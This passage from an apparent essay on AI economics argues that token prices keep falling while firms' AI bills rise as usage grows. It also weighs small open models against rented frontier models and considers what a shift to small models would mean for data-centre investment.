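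A small model that catches up with last year's frontier can still cost more to use than a rented one. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that frontier laboratories also keep cutting the price of any given level of ability, so open models threaten them less than people think. If the cost of today's 55-cent task fell 13-fold in a year, it would be about 4 cents, compared with about 29 cents to run the task on a developer's own graphics card.

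Tabarrok's argument is a weaker case for closed models in particular, because open models are sometimes the cheapest. Willison describes an Artificial Analysis chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, cost about $0.028 a task, while other models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much. DeepSeek V4 Flash is too large to run on an ordinary laptop, so its low price favours renting an open model from a host. A firm considering a small model on its own machine has to compare the cost with that price too.

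### Why bills rise while prices fall

Cheaper tokens reduce a firm's bill only if its use doesn't grow enough to cancel the saving. Suppose the price of the example firm's 40,000 tasks falls by 40%, from $22,000 to $13,200 a month. In response, each developer starts giving an agent one long job a day, which uses ten times as many tokens as a standard task. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, each long job costs $11, so 4,000 of them cost $44,000 a month. Although no price has gone up, the total bill rises to $57,200, about 2.6 times what it was.

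Small models could take over many of the firm's original tasks in this example, but those tasks now account for less than a quarter of the bill. Demand is likely to keep moving towards harder work, because even the best models still fail at plenty of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. As models improve on such tasks, firms will have new reasons to pay for the most capable models.

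The newest models can also cost more than the ones they replace. GPT-6 Astra's list prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it matched Claude Fable 5.1 on coding at about 60% of the cost (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *The Price of Progress* finds that running frontier models on benchmarks has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. The price of a fixed level of ability can still fall over the same period.

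Some bills rise because a discount ends. *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t* (Murphy, 2026) describes the software company Pylon, whose annual Anthropic bill was on course to rise from about $400,000 to $1.4 million when it passed 150 seats. Above that number, Pylon would have to move from a plan that included usage to one that charged for tokens separately. The company responded by setting spending limits.

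*'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'* (Hale, 2026) reports a more dramatic forecast, that AI coding costs will overtake developers' salaries by 2028. The example firm pays $14,400 a month for a developer at $90 an hour, 131 times the $110 it spends on that developer's agent tasks at Opus 5.5 prices. It is hard to see how spending could grow that much while people still review the work. A developer who did nothing but review tasks, at five minutes each, could check 1,920 a month. Running those tasks would cost $1,056, or 7% of the developer's pay.

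The forecast could come true only if agents did far larger tasks or people stopped reviewing most of the results. Both are possible, and a firm with very good automatic tests might move in that direction. For an ordinary team, the forecast is a poor basis for a budget, and buying a server now to avoid a bill of that size would be a mistake.

### What a shift to small models would mean for data centres

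Belcak and colleagues compare the $57 billion companies invested in cloud infrastructure in 2024 with the $5.6 billion market for the language-model services it was meant to host. They write that investors accepted the tenfold gap because they expected large central models to remain the standard and to deliver returns within three to four years. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the risk, since data centres last for years and are also used to train models.

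Both investment and use are now much larger. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, about seven times the 2024 market in Belcak and colleagues' comparison. This spending is income for the companies that rent machines to Anthropic, though some of the money may come from investors rather than customers. The capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

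Falling prices make it harder to earn back such investments. If the price of a given piece of work falls by 40% a year, an owner has to sell 4.6 times as much work after three years to earn the same revenue. Better software makes up for some of this by getting more tokens from the same chip.

A large shift to small models would reduce demand further, but perhaps only briefly. Suppose small models handled 60% of all agent calls, the share Belcak and colleagues estimate for the coding agent MetaGPT, and each of those calls needed a tenth of the computation. Total computation would fall by 54%. If demand otherwise kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as capacity did, it would return to its old level in about six months. If demand grew by only 50% a year, the recovery would take nearly two years, and a company that had borrowed to build capacity could be in trouble well before then.

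The effect on data centres also depends on where the small models run. A small model hosted in a data centre can use the same chips, buildings and power supply as a large one. Operators' main loss would be the extra money spent on racks that connect 72 chips closely, because small models hardly need those connections. Laboratories would have more to lose, since competition from the many hosts able to offer the same open model would reduce their margins. Only models on office servers and laptops would take work away from data centres altogether, and high memory prices currently make those machines expensive.

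The usual reply is that lower prices raise total demand. Murphy points out that companies used far more computing, storage and bandwidth as each became cheaper. For spending to rise, use has to grow by more than enough to offset the lower price, so a 40% price cut requires at least 67% more use. Uber's total spending stayed roughly stable while its requests multiplied, which suggests that growth on this scale is realistic for agents. It is less likely for line completion, because a programmer can read only so many suggestions.

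Phillips (2026) notes in *The AI boom has a new complication* that falling token prices have already raised doubts about whether demand can justify the building boom. GPU rents are a better guide to whether chips are being used. If more efficient models were leaving many chips idle, rents should fall along with token prices, but Phillips found that rents rose in 2026 as token prices fell.
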